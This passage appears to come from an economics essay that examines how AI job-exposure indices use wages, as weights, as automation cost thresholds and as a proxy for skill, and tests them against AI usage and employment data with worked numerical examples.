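where xᵢⱼ is the survey's rating for application i and αᵢ is the weight of that application. The exposure of occupation k is then

Σ AⱼLⱼₖIⱼₖ / Σ LⱼₖIⱼₖ,

where L and I are the prevalence and importance of ability j in the occupation. Suppose written comprehension has an exposure of 0.9 and arm-hand steadiness 0.1. An occupation that gives them weights of 12 and 4 scores (10.8 + 0.4) / 16 = 0.70. With the weights reversed, it scores 0.30.

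Felten and colleagues measured exposure to language models alone by setting every weight αᵢ to 0 except the one for language modeling. The new scores correlated at 0.979 with the original scores, which weighted all ten applications equally, including video games and image generation. The index probably separates desk work from physical work more than it distinguishes one kind of AI from another.

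Neither formula uses wages. Both groups of researchers compared their finished scores with wages and found that better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed to AI.

### Wages as weights

To turn exposure scores into dollars, an index can weight each occupation by its wage bill, the number of workers multiplied by their average pay. The exposed share of all wages is

Σ Nₖwₖeₖ / Σ Nₖwₖ,

where Nₖ is the number of workers in occupation k, wₖ their average pay and eₖ their exposure.

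Suppose occupation A has 100 workers who earn $100,000 each, and occupation B has 300 who earn $30,000. Their wage bills are $10 million and $9 million.

| What AI can do | Exposure by headcount | Exposure by wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of A and 60% of B | 50% | 39% |
| 60% of A and 20% of B | 30% | 41% |

The first case is much larger by headcount, but the second is slightly larger by wage bill. Headcount is more useful to a government estimating how many people may need retraining, while the wage bill is more useful for estimating what employers could save. Economists weight industries by cost for a similar reason.

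Wage weights also magnify errors in the scores of well-paid occupations. If an index overstates occupation A's exposure by 10 percentage points, the headcount total rises by 2.5 points but the wage-bill total rises by 5.3.

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known wage-weighted total. The researchers cataloged over 13,000 AI tools and used a language model, with human review, to infer which skills each tool can perform. They then scored each occupation from 0 to 100% based on the importance, prevalence and automatability of its skills. Weighted by wages, the scores for technology work add up to 2.2% of US pay, and those for a wider range of office work add up to 11.7%.

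The paper describes the formula only in words, and its dollar figures are hard to reproduce. It equates the 11.7% with $1.2 trillion, but 11.7% of the stated $9.4 trillion wage bill is $1.1 trillion. The 2.2% corresponds to $211 billion across 1.9 million technology workers, or $111,000 each. That is about a full salary, so either the figure covers those workers' entire pay or the 1.9 million are full-time equivalents.

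The larger problem is that Chopra and colleagues count a skill as automatable if a language model can use some existing tool for it. They also assume that if AI performs a skill in one occupation, AI can also perform it in others. A tool's description shows what the tool is for, but not how often the tool's output would be acceptable.

Wages can also measure losses that have already happened. In *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026), the Center for AI Safety announced a tool that combines job cuts companies attribute to AI with the average salary of the workers, and expresses the result per person in each state. In its simplest form, the calculation is

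wage loss per person = job cuts × average salary / population.

For 1,000 job cuts at an annual salary of $90,000 in a state of a million people, the dashboard's loss figure is $90 per person. This leaves out re-employment, new jobs and productivity gains. If everyone laid off found an equally well-paid job after three months, the actual loss would be $22.50 per person. The calculation also relies on companies' explanations for their layoffs, so it can't show whether AI was able to do the work.

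### Wages as the cost AI must beat

A company deciding whether to automate a task compares the cost of an AI system with what it pays people. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, made this comparison for 414 tasks that involve looking at something, such as checking products for defects. A task counts as worth automating if computer vision could do it and the system would cost less than the workers. The yearly cost of the workers is

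wage × 1.45 × share of duties × number of workers,

where 1.45 adds benefits. Svanberg and colleagues add up this cost over the system's five-year life, discounting later years by 5% a year.

Their example is a bakery with five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their work checking ingredients. This costs about $14,400 a year in wages, or about $95,000 over five years with benefits and discounting. The cheapest system they consider needs no paid data or computing, only a small engineering team. It costs $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain, or about $723,000 over the same five years with discounting. A bakery would need about 38 bakers for the system to pay for itself, or 19 if they earned twice as much.

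High pay makes a task more attractive to automate but doesn't affect whether the system can spot spoiled flour, which Svanberg and colleagues model separately. They surveyed people familiar with each task about how accurate the work has to be, and the cost of building a system rises steeply with the accuracy required.

Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay in US businesses, and automating them was worthwhile for 23% of that pay. With the cheapest system, the share rose to 49%. These estimates assume that each company builds its own system, and a general-purpose model that can already read images could cost much less. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models companies that can choose how accurate a system to buy, including one that automates only part of a task. It estimates that automation is worthwhile for about 11% of vision-task pay if each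 company automates separately, and for far more if one system can serve the whole economy.

### Wages as a sign of difficulty

The third use is to treat high pay as a sign that work takes skill and will therefore be hard for AI. None of the indices has this assumption in its formula, but people make it when they interpret the results, for example by expecting AI to reach the best-paid occupations last. Felten and colleagues come close to using wages as a measure of skill when they explain the link between pay and exposure by noting that the most exposed jobs are white-collar work that people might call "high-skilled". But they conclude that this work is more exposed to AI.

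Their list of the most exposed occupations illustrates that pay is a poor guide to exposure. Telemarketers rank first, and judges, who earn far more, rank 17th. Dishwashers are poorly paid, as telemarketers are, but Anthropic found no significant use of its Claude models for dishwashers' work.

O\*NET has a more direct measure of skill, which groups occupations into five "job zones" by the education, experience and training they require. Eloundou and colleagues report the share of workers in each zone whose occupations have an exposure above 50%:

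| Job zone | Share of workers in highly exposed occupations |
|---|---|
| 1 (least preparation) | 0% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 5 (most preparation) | 26% |

Exposure mostly rises from zone 1 to zone 5, whereas we would expect it to fall if skill made work hard for AI. These ratings are judgments about saving time, so they are weak evidence of how well AI would do the work alone.

If wages do not predict AI success, this third use fails, because it has no other information about AI. The other two uses still work because they get that information elsewhere. A wage-weighted total uses the exposure scores, and a cost comparison uses a separate estimate of what a good enough system would cost. In both, the wage only measures what employers pay people.

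### A lawyer who formats documents

Even a correct wage for a job can be a poor measure of the market price of one of its tasks. Suppose a lawyer who costs $150 an hour spends 600 hours a year formatting documents. An index that spreads the lawyer's pay evenly over the hours values the formatting at $90,000. If freelancers sell the same work for $15 an hour, its market price is $9,000.

Spreading the lawyer's $300,000 in pay evenly across all hours also undervalues the rest of the job. If the formatting is worth $9,000, the remaining 1,400 hours account for $291,000, or about $208 an hour rather than $150.

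The right figure depends on what happens to the 600 hours. If AI does the formatting and the lawyer fills the time with legal work that clients will pay for, the firm gains up to $90,000, minus the cost of the AI. If there is no more legal work and the lawyer keeps the same salary, the firm saves nothing. If the firm was about to hire a freelancer for the formatting, AI saves it at most $9,000.

A sensible firm that hasn't already hired the freelancer may have its reasons. The files may be confidential, or the lawyer may spot errors while formatting, and explaining the work takes time. But even if the lawyer needed 60 hours a year to brief and check the freelancer, the real cost of handing the work over would be $18,000, still only a fifth of the index's $90,000.

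Svanberg and colleagues divide wages by O\*NET's importance ratings instead of by hours. If formatting made up only 10% of the total importance of the lawyer's tasks, it would be assigned $30,000 of the lawyer's pay. That is closer to the market price, but importance ratings are not prices either, since a quick signature can be very important even though almost anyone can make one. The two weightings could also give different answers about how pay changes once AI takes over the simple or the expert part of a job.

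### Licensing, rents and location

Part of a wage pays for things unrelated to any task. Licensing laws limit who may practice medicine or law, which can raise pay by keeping competitors out. These laws can also stop an employer from using AI to save that wage. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, and Anthropic agrees that a language model could speed up this task but has not seen Claude do it. If the law requires a doctor to approve each refill, AI can save some of the doctor's time, but the employer still needs a doctor.

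Economists use the term "rent" for any pay above the minimum a worker would accept for a job. Suppose a profitable bank pays an accountant $120,000, and an equally good accountant earns $80,000 elsewhere for the same work. A wage-weighted index counts the first accountant 1.5 times as much. That weight correctly reflects how much the bank could save, but $40,000 of the saving would be a loss to the accountant rather than a gain to the economy, like the profit a freelancer loses when replaced by AI.

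Regional pay differences affect the dollar value of exposed work more than its share of wages. O\*NET describes an accountant's tasks the same way nationwide, so the exposure score is the same in every state. If every wage in one state is 20% higher than in another with the same mix of jobs, its exposed wages per worker are also 20% higher, but the exposed share of its wage bill is identical. The share can change when the pay gap varies by occupation. If only accountants earn more in the first state, its exposed share changes even though AI can do the same work in both states.

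Official wage data also miss most freelancers in online labor markets. Eloundou and colleagues note that their employment and wage figures mainly cover people who are not self-employed.

### Checks against AI use

If exposure scores are accurate, people should use AI more for exposed tasks. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic found support for this in Claude's records in 2026. Tasks rated E1 accounted for 68% of Claude use and tasks rated E0 for 3%. E1 tasks make up about 13.5% of tasks in the index, so their share of use is about five times their share of tasks.

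The scores are much worse at identifying which exposed tasks people use Claude for. Mouchel and colleagues compared pairs of tasks, one with significant Claude use and one without. Eloundou and colleagues' score ranked the used task higher 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Among tasks the score already rated E1 or E2, the figure was 54%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. This is compatible with Anthropic's 68%, which measures the amount of use, because a few very popular tasks can account for much of that use. A newer set of ratings from seven open AI models reached 64% to 67% on the same test.

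Even the 77% overstates how well the scores agree with actual use, because Anthropic's measure counts use only for tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as exposed. A used task can therefore never have a score of zero. The same filter contributes to the 0.64 correlation between the scores and Anthropic's measure across occupations. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) concludes that a hybrid score of this kind can't serve as independent evidence of how many workers have adopted AI.

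Claude's users also differ from the workforce as a whole. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, report that computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude, while food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations. An index based on these conversations will tend to give low scores to work that Claude's users don't do, whether or not AI could help with it. When Mouchel and colleagues adjusted their ratings to fit Claude use, the average exposure of the best-paid fifth of workers rose from 3.9 to 4.9 times that of the worst-paid fifth.

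Surveys of workers avoid this problem. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, found that people in more exposed occupations were much more likely to use generative AI. The result also held with Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings. This is better evidence that the scores capture where AI is relevant, but it doesn't test whether AI succeeds, because people also use AI for work it does badly.

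### Checks against employment

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll data on millions of US workers up to June 2026 and finds no sign of widespread job losses. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had changed at the same rate as in less exposed ones. The paper finds no similar shortfall among older, more experienced workers. The exposure scores seem to pick out occupations where something has changed for young people, although causes other than AI could have affected the same occupations.

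Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. But it found that official forecasts of job growth to 2034 were lower for occupations with more observed Claude use, by 0.6 percentage points for every 10 points of exposure. Eloundou and colleagues' scores alone were not linked to these forecasts. Yin and Ogut recalculated Anthropic's result using each occupation's share of the workforce instead of its share of Claude conversations, and the link shrank by 45%.

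They also show how much such results depend on the source of the usage data. They kept the task scores and statistical method the same and changed only whose conversations went into the index. The estimated effect on employment varied by a factor of 1.9 and changed sign when they used conversations from Claude's business users instead of its consumer users.

Different indices often agree. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.954 between Eloundou and colleagues' scores and those of the International Labour Organization. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Jobs* (2025) found similar labor-market results with five exposure measures. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because indices that start from similar task descriptions and make similar judgments can share the same mistakes.

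Svanberg and colleagues tested whether their cost comparison predicts unemployment. Together with the share of vision tasks, it explained 10.9% of the variation in unemployment risk between 2010 and 2020, as much as or more than the older exposure measures they compared it with. But their results also suggest that most companies would not have found computer vision worth buying, so the measure may reflect other features of those occupations, such as how often factories lay people off.

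### The case for a common unit

Researchers who build exposure indices say the indices measure potential. Eloundou and colleagues call their score an estimate of technical capacity and do not predict when or whether companies will adopt AI. Chopra and colleagues compare their index to a map of earthquake zones, which shows where damage is possible but not when an earthquake will come. By this standard, low AI use in an exposed occupation does not prove the index wrong.

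The reply is reasonable, but it makes the indices hard to test. Unlike earthquake maps, which are based on records of past earthquakes, most exposure scores are based on judgments about what AI could do. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* argues that we can't yet know whether current estimates are correct. Testing AI systems on a random sample of O\*NET tasks would be a start, since it would measure capability without waiting for companies to adopt AI.

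Defenders also argue that an index needs a common unit to add a nurse's shift to an accountant's report, and that wages are available for nearly every occupation. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that wage weights hide differences between tasks within an occupation, as in the lawyer's case. Hours are also a common unit, and weighting by hours doesn't value one person's time above another's. An index could easily report wages, hours and the number of workers.

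Using prices for individual tasks would correct the lawyer's $90,000 figure more directly. Online labor markets already have prices for formatting, data entry, translation and many other tasks that salaried workers do. Those prices would need adjusting for location, and a law firm might well pay more than the going rate for someone it trusts with confidential files.
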